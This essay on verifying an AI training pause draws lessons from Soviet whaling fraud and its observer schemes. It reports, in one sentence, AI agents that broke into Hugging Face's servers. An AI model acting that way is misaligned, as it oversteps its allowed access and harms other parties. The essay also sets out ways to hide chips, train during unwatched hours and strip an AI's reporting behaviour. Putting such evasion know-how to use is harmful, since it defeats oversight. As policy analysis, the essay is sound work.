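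Chips can be matched to a register more easily than models can. Japan and Norway keep DNA registers of the whales that their sellers may lawfully offer, so meat that matches no whale on the register should be illegal. By 2010 neither country had given the IWC independent access to its register, so outsiders could not check meat against it themselves. Similarly, if an inspector found a chip that was not on a chip register, or was not at its registered location, that would be evidence of a violation. All the main parties would need their own copy of the register, so that no government could quietly add an unregistered chip after inspectors found it.

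### Chips that have already leaked

Smuggling despite American export controls gives some idea of how many chips could escape a tracking system. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have bought them through companies in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

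These figures do not predict how well a pause would work. Nobody was tracking every chip from the factory, and the countries the chips passed through had little reason to stop the trade, so fewer chips should be smuggled under a pause that most governments supported. But most of the smugglers were private traders. A government that wanted to hide chips would have more money and could use its own customs officers.

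Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centers, which involves no smuggling. The chips stay at the locations listed in the sales records, and their owners may report them honestly. Only the data center's customer records would show who was using them. So some of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to an owner were doing work for someone else.

In the 1960s and 1970s, Japan's whaling industry ran joint operations with partners in countries outside the International Whaling Commission (IWC) and took all the meat and oil. Ivashchenko and Clapham think this was a way to avoid the whaling convention's restrictions. An AI agreement would therefore also need to cover chips that its members rent in countries outside it.

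### How many chips could stay hidden

One MIRI researcher guessed, without a detailed calculation, that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go unmonitored under the group's draft agreement. Owners might hide chips before the agreement took effect. They might also adapt large numbers of gaming chips, although the researcher thought inspectors would probably notice this.

The AI Futures Project modeled the problem in more detail for its Plan A scenario. It assumed that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforced its side competently. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That share is small, but the world would have far more chips by then, and the median estimate for the secret project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That figure does not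 allow for the chance that someone would find the chips later.

In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, out of about 200 million worldwide. One of the scenario's authors argued that the project would fall behind because legal developers had so much more compute. This is also why Plan A lets data centers keep growing but restricts better algorithms, which can leak to a secret project in a way that a large stock of chips cannot.

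That argument does not help the MIRI draft as much. If nobody may train a larger model, a secret project does not have to outpace legal developers to get ahead. The danger then depends on how much the hidden chips can train, however small their share of the world's total. Under MIRI's approach, though, the hidden stock should shrink each year, because chips eventually fail and a secret project cannot easily replace them if inspectors track all new ones.

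### What hidden chips could train

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total for one run is:

training compute = number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 29 days |
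| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7 hours |
| 500,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 83 minutes |

These figures assume that all the chips have fast connections and work on one run without interruption. That is plausible for 10,000 chips in one building. A site with 500,000 chips would use around 500 MW and would be very hard to hide, so a government would probably have to spread the chips across many sites. Slower connections between the sites would reduce how much useful training the chips could do.

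With 10,000 hidden chips, a government could exceed the MIRI limit in three days. In 90 days it could do about eight times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1's training needed, though still far less than the largest models needed. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 16 times as much as the 90-day run.

Developers rarely publish how much compute their training runs use, so the size of the largest runs of 2026 has to be estimated. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it had in the past, the largest runs reached roughly 2 × 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. A 90-day run on 500,000 hidden chips would use 60% to 80% as much compute. It would also exceed the looser limit of 10^27 FLOP in two other proposals for an AI agreement.

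A small hidden stock of chips could also become more dangerous during a long pause. If a secret team made its algorithms three times more efficient each year, after three years it could use 10,000 chips to train a model in 90 days that would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, which is more than the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The team would probably progress more slowly, because it would have fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments than the whole industry has now. But it could train for much longer than 90 days.

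Finding every hidden chip is unrealistic, and searching for buildings alone could not enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. Governments can still reduce the number of hidden chips inspectors will have to look for. Every month of untracked production adds to the chips that someone could hide, so the United States and China would gain from registering new chips now, even if they took years to agree on a pause.

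## Choosing inspectors and giving them access

Inspectors can use a chip register to find out which buildings to visit, but what they find there depends on who pays them, how much of the time they are watching and what the owner is required to show them. Soviet whaling fleets carried Soviet inspectors for decades and foreign observers from 1972, yet illegal catches continued under both.

### Inspectors employed by the whaling ministry

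Under the 1963 rules reproduced in *Agreement on Observer Scheme for Whaling* (1964), the national inspectors, at least two on each factory ship, were supposed to provide "twenty-four hour inspection". On paper, this was better coverage than the foreign observers later provided.

Soviet inspectors worked for the ministry in charge of whaling. At first this was the Ministry of Food and Light Industry, which also licensed whalers, enforced the rules and prosecuted offenders. The Ministry of Fisheries later took over. The same ministry paid both the inspector and the captain, even when the inspector was not under the captain's direct command. Inspectors also received every kind of production bonus, including some that the scientists aboard did not get.

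The inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* wrote in their report for 1967, translated by Ivashchenko and colleagues, that their main task was "assisting with fulfilment of the State plan targets" and reducing violations of the whaling rules.

An inspector who took the rules seriously had to spend months at sea with people whose bonuses he was threatening. Some inspectors tried to stop illegal hunting, usually with little success, but they had more success keeping the ship's internal records accurate. When the *Dalniy Vostok* inspectors found managers recording several undersized whales as a smaller number of legal ones, they objected and the practice stopped. Accurate internal records were useful to the ministry, but sparing the whales would have reduced its production.

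### Seventeen years of delay

Norway proposed putting foreign observers on the fleets in 1954 or 1955 (accounts differ), but procedural rules kept the idea off the IWC's formal agenda until 1957. The Soviet Union then set a series of conditions, which Ivashchenko and Clapham found in the IWC's records and other histories.

| Period | Soviet condition |
|---|---|
| 1959–61 | Every country whaling in the Antarctic must first belong to the convention |
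| Before the 1962 quota agreement | Observers on Soviet fleets must come from communist countries |
| 1962–63 | All five Antarctic whaling countries must first ratify the quota agreement |
| 1964 | The quotas must first be revised |
| 1965 | The quotas must be revised, and the scheme must also cover land stations that catch Antarctic whales |

None of the other four Antarctic whaling countries was communist, so the second condition would have kept out every observer from a competing fleet.

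Soviet officials knew that observers would find violations, because they had heard at the 1961 meeting in Moscow that 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch broke the rules. Scientists on the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* expected foreign inspection "in the very near future" and predicted that humpbacks would then disappear from the catch.

The evidence that the Soviet delegation was stalling to protect the fraud is strong but circumstantial. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite no order to delay, and the other internal reports they found do not mention the observer scheme. They think the Soviet demand for new quotas was probably a delaying tactic, but it may also have been a real attempt to get a larger share. Japan also helped delay the scheme. In 1964 it refused to discuss quotas until everyone had accepted the observer rules, while the Soviet Union refused to accept the rules until the quotas changed.

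Some of the Soviet conditions were reasonable. Japanese land stations were falsifying their catches, and the scheme that finally took effect covered land stations. A government can use good arguments to delay inspection, and the other parties then have to spend years answering them.

The five countries signed an observer agreement in London on 28 October 1963, but it would take effect only when all five had formally accepted it. UK Parliament's treaty record, *Agreement concerning an International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships* (1963), lists acceptances by Japan, the Netherlands and Norway on the day they signed and by the United Kingdom in December, but none by the Soviet Union. The agreement was due to expire along with the 1962 quota agreement, so the Soviet government could block it by not accepting it before then. It lapsed after the 1965–66 season, and no observer ever sailed under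 it.

A working group started again in 1966. IWC members accepted a new scheme in 1971, and observers joined the fleets in 1972. *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* concludes that the damage to the whale populations was severe by then.

Whaling remained legal throughout the delay, and the fleets kept hunting. Negotiators of an AI pause could remove the incentive to stall by requiring the chips in any large data center to stay off until inspectors are inside, so that each month of delay costs the owner money. A rule that needs every party's acceptance before it takes effect, as the 1963 agreement did, lets the least willing party decide when it starts.

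### How five countries' observers became an exchange between two

The 1963 agreement was better designed than the scheme that replaced it. Under the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*, each country could nominate one observer for every foreign fleet, and the IWC would make the appointments. A Soviet factory ship could have carried Norwegian, British, Dutch and Japanese observers at the same time. The IWC would have paid each observer £750 a season, and their governments could have added to this. The observers could have taken instructions only from the IWC.

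The rule adopted in 1971 was looser. Factory ships and land stations would receive "such observers as the member countries may arrange", according to *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Whaling Convention Of 1946*. The IWC still appointed the observers, but the governments that nominated them now paid them.

The delay had also reduced the choice of observers. By 1972 only Japan and the Soviet Union still sent factory fleets to the Antarctic, and they agreed to place observers on each other's fleets. The Norwegians, who had accused Soviet whalers of cheating in 1960, no longer had a fleet there. Whaling countries elsewhere made similar arrangements, including one between Canada, Iceland and Norway for their coastal stations (*International Observer Scheme For Land-Based Whaling Stations In The North Atlantic Area*, 1972).

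Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets at sea, and every observer it sent to them came from its own whaling industry. An observer who reported illegal catches could have reduced his country's meat supply and might have led Soviet observers to look harder at Japanese ships. In *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues call the two-country arrangement and the observers' vested interest major failings and advise against reviving the scheme for any future commercial whaling.

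### Green whales and air whales

In 2009 the former Soviet whale biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two colleagues told the IWC's Scientific Committee that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet had kept falsifying its catches of minke whales, a small species, after the observers arrived. For decades most people had assumed that Soviet cheating ended at that point. Ivashchenko and colleagues quote the explanation Mikhalev's group gave.

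The ministry's production target was still separate from the catch quota. The ministry calculated production from a table that gave a weight for each length of whale, and the weights were too high because they made no allowance for thin or rotten animals. To meet the target, a crew could search for bigger whales, or kill three minke whales and report two larger ones. Crews used the term "green whale" for a whale they killed but did not record.

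An "air whale" was the opposite, a whale that existed only in the records. Crews invented air whales to meet a catch target for a particular area, or to account for products that the recorded whales could not have yielded. They had to be careful not to invent too many, because the ministry might raise the next year's target after a very good season.

Some observers took part in the misreporting. Phil Clapham told Hakai Magazine that a Japanese observer would ask the crew for the score, as if it were a football match, and they would answer "3-2", meaning three whales killed and two recorded.

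The crews deceived other observers, or at least gave them an excuse not to look. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes a party on a Soviet ship in the North Pacific in 1972. A crew member invited the Japanese observer to celebrate his absent wife's birthday while others hauled up a blue whale and cut it apart. Catcher boats radioed ahead when they had an illegal whale, and the crew had to keep the observer off the deck for only about half an hour. Soviet fleets killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

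The observer was supposed to watch the fleet's operations day and night, which one person cannot do. Flensing crews, who cut up the whales, worked in two 12-hour shifts. An observer who watched for 12 hours a day would have seen half of the whales if they had arrived at random times, but the crew could hold back an illegal one until he went to bed.

### How much the observers changed

Large-scale illegal whaling stopped in 1972, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham. The observers may not have been the only cause, since whale populations were shrinking and some ships were old. The catches of the three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic just before the observer scheme began help separate these causes.

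| Season | Blue whale units killed | Sperm whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 2,674 | 5,441 |
| 1969–70 | 2,570 | 7,424 |
| 1970–71 | 2,405 | 6,742 |
| 1971–72 | 2,134 | 11,221 |

The catch of baleen whales fell by a fifth over these seasons, which fits a shrinking supply, but it did not collapse. In 1971–72 the Soviet fleets alone took 93% of the 2,300 units allowed to all countries combined. Sperm whale catches doubled. Whalers could evidently still find plenty of whales to kill illegally.

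The age of the ships explains even less of the sudden change. The two oldest factory ships stopped whaling in 1967 and 1969. The other five were all still in use in 1972, and the first of them stopped whaling in 1975. Ageing ships and scarce whales better explain the industry's decline later in the 1970s.

Depletion does explain why some protected species nearly disappeared from the catch. Soviet fleets had made about nine-tenths of their Southern Hemisphere humpback kills by 1963, so few humpbacks were left to protect when observers arrived in 1972.

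The IWC lowered the minimum length for sperm whales in the same year that the observers started work, which accounts for another part of the fall. In 1967, 86% of the *Vladivostok* fleet's catch was below the legal length. Regardless of the observers, many whales that would have been illegal to catch in 1971 were therefore legal a year later.

Soviet minke whale catches are difficult to reconcile with the cheating ending abruptly in 1972. Ivashchenko and Clapham's table shows that the Soviet Union killed 49,905 minke whales in the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986 and reported 17,079. It does not show when the unreported 32,826 were killed, but many of these deaths may date from after 1972, because whalers turned to minke whales in large numbers only after the bigger species had become scarce. Reporting two whales for every three killed would hide only a third of the catch, whereas two-thirds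 of the minke catch is missing from the reported figure. Either the cheating was much heavier than the stories suggest or the reported figure is incomplete.

The observers probably caused most of the sudden drop in open, large-scale cheating, although nobody can say exactly how much. In 1966 one fleet killed 4,391 whales illegally, more than any crew could have hidden from an honest observer by distracting him. With observers aboard, a crew had to hide illegal whales one at a time or win the observer over. Observers therefore limited the fraud even when they missed individual whales, as long as they were honest.

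Sidney Holt concluded that whaling needs a "watertight" international system. Lars Walløe, a whale scientist at the University of Oslo, replied in the same Science article that people have less incentive to deceive now that they hunt whales for meat and not oil. The years after 1972 count against that argument, since the meat trade was one reason for the observers to ignore violations.

### Who employs and chooses AI inspectors

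An AI agreement would repeat the first whaling system if each government inspected its own data centers and reported the results. The worst employer for inspectors would be a ministry that also had to keep the country's AI industry competitive. Auditors whom an AI company can hire and fire have a similar conflict of interest.

The inspected parties can still fund the inspections. Under the 1963 whaling agreement, the IWC would have paid the observers and recovered the money from the whaling countries, half in proportion to their quotas and half to their number of fleets. An AI agreement could charge the owner of every registered chip a fee and have an international body pay the inspectors. It should forbid owners from giving inspectors bonuses, housing or hospitality.

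Using a rival's inspectors is attractive because they would want to find violations. The MIRI draft relies partly on this when it requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs. So does a Plan A critic's suggestion that the two countries post officials in each other's laboratories.

Japan and the Soviet Union were also rivals. They argued over quotas in the mid-1960s, yet within a decade Japanese observers were ignoring illegally caught whales on Soviet ships. The United States and China might likewise each tolerate a modest violation by the other if both were mainly worried about losing their lead over everyone else. Requiring two signatures protects against cheating by one government, but it does little if both governments are willing to overlook each other's violations.

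A third inspector from another country would make such an understanding harder to keep secret. The parties would have to choose that country with care, because a government that depends on American chips or Chinese investment might have as much reason to stay quiet as a buyer of Soviet whale meat had. Before accepting a country's inspectors, the parties could ask what that country would lose if its inspectors reported a violation.

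Individual inspectors may also have conflicts of interest. People who can read training code have mostly worked for AI developers, and they may own shares in one or hope to go back. An agreement could require inspectors to sell their shares and wait several years before taking a job in the industry, but this would discourage many of the best candidates. Dividing the work could reduce the number of these experts needed, because counting chips and checking cables requires much less inside knowledge than judging whether a program uses a forbidden method.

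A host government will also want a say in who inspects its sites. It has a legitimate reason to refuse someone it believes is a spy, but an unlimited right of refusal would let it choose its own inspectors, as the Soviet minister tried to do. The parties could allow each host a few refusals a year and choose inspectors by lot from the remaining names. Rotating inspectors regularly would make it harder for a site's owner to befriend or bribe them.

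### How continuous the watch has to be

Whalers needed half an hour without an observer to process an illegal whale. The table shows how much a data center could compute during unobserved periods of different lengths if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

| Unwatched time | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
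| 8 hours | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

In a data center with 10,000 chips, half an hour is too short even to reach the MIRI draft's threshold for approval and monitoring. But developers can save a partly trained model and continue later, so an owner who trained only during the eight hours when inspectors slept could pass 10^24 FLOP in nine nights, or in one night at the larger site.

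Instruments can monitor the computing all night, but people have to protect them from tampering. An owner might need only minutes to reroute a cable or cover a camera, so inspectors have to be able to respond quickly at any hour. They also should not work alone, because two inspectors from different countries are harder to recruit, or to distract with a party, than one.

Keeping two inspectors at a site all the time takes about ten people. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 of them, so each post needs just over five people. There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so staffing all of them would take about 3,500 to 14,000 inspectors.

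Inspectors would cost little compared with the chips they monitor. If each cost $200,000 a year, a site with about ten inspectors would need about $2 million a year, while 10,000 H100s cost around $310 million at 2025 prices. Finding thousands of qualified people whom both sides trust would be harder than paying them.

This approach does not extend to the 10,000 or more sites that use over 0.1 MW, which would need at least 100,000 inspectors. Owners would have to move their AI chips into fewer, larger buildings, as the MIRI draft proposes, or accept cameras, seals on the equipment and surprise visits. The visits have to be unpredictable because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can avoid being caught, even if they come often.

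### What inspectors may see

The 1963 whaling agreement gave observers the rank of a senior officer and the right to check the species, sex, length and number of the whales and to see all records that the whaling rules required. The Soviet fleets described their illegal catches in secret production reports and inspectors' reports, which the rules did not require. The records open to an observer would have contained mainly the figures that officials had prepared for foreigners.

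AI inspectors would need access to the records that staff use in their work, such as job schedules, electricity bills, equipment orders and internal progress reports. These are hard to falsify without disrupting the work. Auditors inside a company could also compare the records with what researchers tell them. If a team of 50 had no declared project large enough to occupy it, an auditor could ask what the team was doing.

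Inspectors would learn less from watching a data center than they did from watching a whaling ship, because they cannot see what the servers are computing. Cameras cannot show this either, but they can show whether anyone removes a chip or adds a cable. Their main use is therefore to ensure that the chip count and the readings from other instruments remain valid. Inspectors would need the right to install those instruments and to choose which computations to examine.

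Inspectors would also need a private way to report. The 1963 agreement let observers use the ship's radio only for "open communication", which others could read, while Soviet inspectors and officials exchanged coded telegrams. Observers also had to give a written report of any violation to the ship's master or manager and the senior national inspector. This was fair to the accused, but it meant the crew learned exactly what the observer knew. An AI agreement could let owners see and reply to an accusation only after the inspector had sent it.

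Whaling observers had no authority to interfere with the hunt. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could refuse to approve a large training run before it started, but only if the owner had declared it. For undeclared runs, inspectors would need at least the authority to have suspicious equipment switched off and left untouched until someone had examined it.

### Protecting commercial and military secrets

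The length of a dead whale was of little use to a foreign power, but a data center may hold unreleased models, customers' private data and military plans. An inspector could also learn a more efficient training method and take it home, spreading the kind of knowledge that a pause is meant to contain. Even owners who were complying would therefore have good reasons to object to inspections.

Several proposed checks reveal little confidential information. A sensor on a power cable can help distinguish training from other work without reading any data. The traffic-recording device designed by Cankaya and colleagues would give inspectors only hashes, short codes that show whether someone has changed a record. If inspectors challenged a record, a secure facility would examine the data behind it and give them only the result.

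If each answer is yes or no, the answers to the 3,200 challenges in that proposal would reveal at most one bit each, or 400 bytes in total. That is far too little for anyone to steal a model with 100 billion parameters, which takes up 200 billion bytes in a 16-bit format.

However, a valuable idea can be much smaller than a model. If inspectors could ask anything, they might need only a few well-chosen questions to learn which technique a rival was using, so the parties would have to agree on the permitted questions in advance. Even then, inspectors would sometimes learn from the MIRI draft's check for unapproved techniques that a developer had found something new.

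The owner would also worry that a monitoring device was secretly collecting data, and the inspectors would worry that the owner had tampered with it. To reduce both risks, the inspectors could bring more devices than they need. The owner would pick some at random to take apart, and the inspectors would install and seal the rest. If the owner knew what to look for, the inspectors would risk being caught if they had modified even a few devices, and would certainly be caught if they had modified all of them.

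None of this would satisfy a military that refused to admit any foreign inspectors or instruments. Negotiators could instead limit the number of chips at the site, but the limit would have to be very low. About 80 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. A site that small would be little use to a military with serious plans for AI. Several such sites could also pool their computing. Under a limit as strict as MIRI's, a military that wants a large data center would have to accept some monitoring inside it.

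## Protecting insiders and original records

Many people aboard the Soviet whaling fleets knew far more about the illegal catch than any foreign inspector learned. None is known to have made it public while the Soviet Union existed. Proof came afterwards, from a presidential adviser and from scientists who had hidden original records they were supposed to destroy.

### Yablokov's disclosure and the corrected record

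In 1993 Aleksey Yablokov was advising President Boris Yeltsin on ecology and health. That year he told Robert Brownell, an American whale biologist, that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, as ODU Magazine recounts. In November he spoke to marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas. The next year he published a letter in *Nature*, "Validity of whaling data", which Ivashchenko and colleagues cite.

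Yablokov spoke as an official of a new government, about two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Soviet whaling had ended six years before the speech, but the true reports had stayed secret. The 45-year detection lag therefore depended on how long the Soviet state lasted, which an outsider could not have predicted.

Brownell then asked former Soviet whale biologists to help correct the figures. Those who took part included Vyacheslav Zemsky, who had sailed with the fleets since 1946. Nikolai Doroshenko revealed how the northern fleets had destroyed the right whales of the North Pacific. The group was able to begin publishing the true Antarctic catches in 1995 because some members still had the data.

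The North Pacific catch record took much longer to reconstruct. A volume published in 2000 left large gaps, and Yulia Ivashchenko later filled many of them by searching archives in Vladivostok and interviewing former whalers and scientists. One result was a count of 762 right whales killed in the North Pacific, compared with 11 reported. The 2014 table had listed only 681.

Alfred Berzin wrote the preface to his memoir in June 1994 and died in April 1996. The memoir appeared in English in 2008. Berzin wrote that he had never thought of publishing what he had promised to keep secret, and that stronger action against the whaling "was not within our power". Officials sealed the scientists' annual reports with wax and put them in special storage, but did not keep the warnings that scientists gave to closed committees. Even in 2008, the memoir's editors noted that the Russian government wanted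 to review any interpretation of what it called "alternative catch data".

### The records Tormosov kept

Dmitry Tormosov worked on three Soviet factory ships between 1961 and 1974, sometimes as a biologist and sometimes as a national inspector. Scientists used the whale passports, the forms filled in for every catch, to write a report on the season. The ministry and the research institute kept two or three copies of the report. The rules required the passports to be destroyed after a few months, and staff usually burned them.

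Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 passports, most of them from the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. They form a complete record of that fleet's 15 years of whaling. *Science*, citing Brownell, reported that Tormosov removed nearly 60,000 pages from a ministry laboratory one at a time and hid them in his potato cellar. This cannot mean one page per trip, because at one page every working day the job would have taken more than 200 years.

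Tormosov told interviewers that he saved the passports for scientific reasons, because he considered burning them an unacceptable waste of original data. He did not publish the data until the state allowed it. His collection was more useful than a general accusation would have been, because it covered each whale individually and other people could test it against the fleet's reports. Researchers used it to correct the Southern Hemisphere record and later to test Japan's sperm whale lengths.

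Another biologist, Yuri Mikhalev, lost his research job for complaining loudly about the false data. He also gave copies of true records to colleagues in other laboratories. This was a wise precaution because, according to the foreword to Berzin's memoir, people who had led the illegal whaling destroyed much of the surviving data to stop it from coming out under Yeltsin. A change of government can free witnesses to speak, but it also gives the people responsible a reason to destroy evidence quickly.

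### Why so few people spoke

The largest factory ships carried about 560 people, and each of their 15 to 25 catcher boats had a crew of 25 to 31. The two largest fleets both operated from 1961 to 1975, so their crews spent about 28,000 person-years at sea. If only half of those people understood the fraud, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of exposing it, the probability that nobody would expose it was 0.999^14,000, or about one in a million. Either the real chance per person was much lower, or the same pressures kept nearly everyone silent.

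Soviet whalers were under strong pressure to keep the illegal catches secret. The catch data were state secrets, and revealing them was a crime. The fleets preferred to hire married people, who would have had to leave their families behind if they defected. In foreign ports, sailors went ashore in groups of three or four, each with a Communist Party member or an officer who was responsible for preventing defections. Anyone who misbehaved could lose the document that allowed him to work at sea, along with one of the best salaries in the country. Defectors did expose the Soviet biological weapons program, but no defector is known to have exposed the illegal whaling.

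People also kept quiet in Japan, a democracy. In 2002, I. Kondo, who had managed a coastal whaling station, and the biologist T. Kasuya gave the IWC's Scientific Committee the true catches of one Japanese coastal company from 1965 to 1978. This was 24 years after the last season the figures covered. Disclosure is less dangerous in an open society, but people may still wait until their industry has shrunk and their careers are over.

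### A safe way for AI staff to report

Verifiers of a training pause could not wait for a government to fall before hearing from insiders. Baker and colleagues propose a formal program in which each government agrees to let its AI workers talk privately to the verifying body. Unlike spying, this would be lawful in both countries. It also needs no new technology, so it could start before monitoring devices are ready.

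The main technical problem is that a government can watch its own researchers. Encrypted messages do not help someone whose computer contains spyware or whose desk is under a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to visit an office that the verifying body has physically secured. The employer would have to send all the relevant staff regularly, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they talked.

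This would need few interviewers. If 1,000 employees each visited an interviewer for half an hour four times a year, the interviews would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one interviewer works in a year. But companies such as the chipmaker TSMC have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose which ones to interview.

A cheating government might send impostors or leave out the people who knew. Inspectors could compare the names they were given with published research and social media, and check that each person understood their claimed job. They could also show employees the declarations about their own work, on a computer that both sides supervised. An engineer who had never heard of a secret project might still notice that the declaration for their own project listed far more chips than the team had.

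Interviews can also expose a violation even when nobody intends to reveal it, because a large group may struggle to tell the same lie. But Soviet whalers rehearsed their answers on the voyage home, and staff on an AI project could do the same. Inspectors would learn more by asking about ordinary details, such as who worked which shifts, than by asking whether anyone had broken the rules.

Employees also need a reason to take the risk of reporting violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps to collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A treaty might produce no fines to share, so members would have to set up a reward fund in advance. They could discourage false accusations by paying only for claims that inspectors independently confirmed. An AI researcher who reports a violation may never work in the field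 again, so the reward would have to replace many years of high pay.

Baker and colleagues also suggest asylum for whistleblowers. The Soviet fleets' hiring preferences show why the offer should cover their families, including relatives who have not yet left the country. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of the whole approach unclear because neither asylum nor money would necessarily persuade a small team chosen for its loyalty.

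### Current laws and the OpenAI dismissals

Existing laws protect some AI whistleblowers, mainly when they report to their own authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, but the directive leaves classified information to national law.

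These laws were not designed for someone who tells foreign inspectors about a secret government project. In many countries that person could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, as a Soviet whaler could have been. Countries that join a pause would have to change their secrecy laws to make it legal to report a violation to the verifying body, even if the project is classified.

AI employees were asking for better protection before these laws took effect. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes their objection to broad confidentiality agreements. Some insiders do speak publicly, including Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans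 to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

Current employees who share information with outsiders are in a weaker position. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over alleged sharing of sensitive information. Some of the material had reportedly gone to an outside AI safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

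OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

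ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported a different account from the researchers. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

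Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the company's policies allowed. Neither side has alleged a secret training run, but the case shows that an employee can lose a job over contact with an outside investigator whom the employer invited. California's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators like METR. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

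OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* recounts that the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, mainly because it said a document he had shared with outside researchers contained a leak. He said the company had told him it fired him, rather than just warning him, because of a memo about security.

An AI agreement could prevent some of these disputes by listing in advance what staff may disclose. Baker and colleagues would let staff describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code. An independent panel could also decide whether a disclosure was within those limits before an employer punished anyone for it.

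### How many people a secret AI project needs

OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. The companies counted contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who built data centers or supplied equipment. Still, developing a leading model in 2023 or 2024 seems to have taken hundreds of people, compared with the thousands who worked on the Soviet fleets.

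A secret project could probably manage with fewer people, because it would not need a product for customers and could start from published methods or an existing model. It would still need people to obtain chips, run the site and deceive the inspectors. Defeating monitoring equipment might take specialists in hardware security, and one researcher in that field estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200, including graduate students. Inspectors could give most of these specialists a chance to report.

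The number of people who know matters most when each has a reasonable chance of speaking up. If *n* people know and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

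These probabilities are illustrative, and a government would choose people who were less likely to talk. If insiders talked as rarely as they did in the Soviet case, even a project of 1,000 people would probably stay secret for years. Protected reporting channels and rewards could make a large project very risky, but they would help much less against a team of 30.

Using AI to do the work makes such a small team more plausible. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who could report a violation, though humans may remain as leaders, data center staff and supervisors. If AI cut the number of people who knew about a project from 300 to 30, the chance of a report in the first year would fall from 95% to 26%, even with good protection. With 30 people, the chance over three years would be about 60%, but the forbidden model might be finished by then.

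Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that controlled the model could try to remove this behavior, although the people who did so would become potential witnesses. The government could also run the model in a building with no connection to the outside, which would leave it no way to report. Inspectors therefore could not count on AI to replace human whistleblowers.

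### Logs that cannot quietly disappear

Original records become more important when there are fewer human witnesses. AI workers receive instructions and return their work as text and code, so a data center can keep a detailed log of what they do. A government would be as tempted to delete that log as Soviet officials were to burn whale passports.

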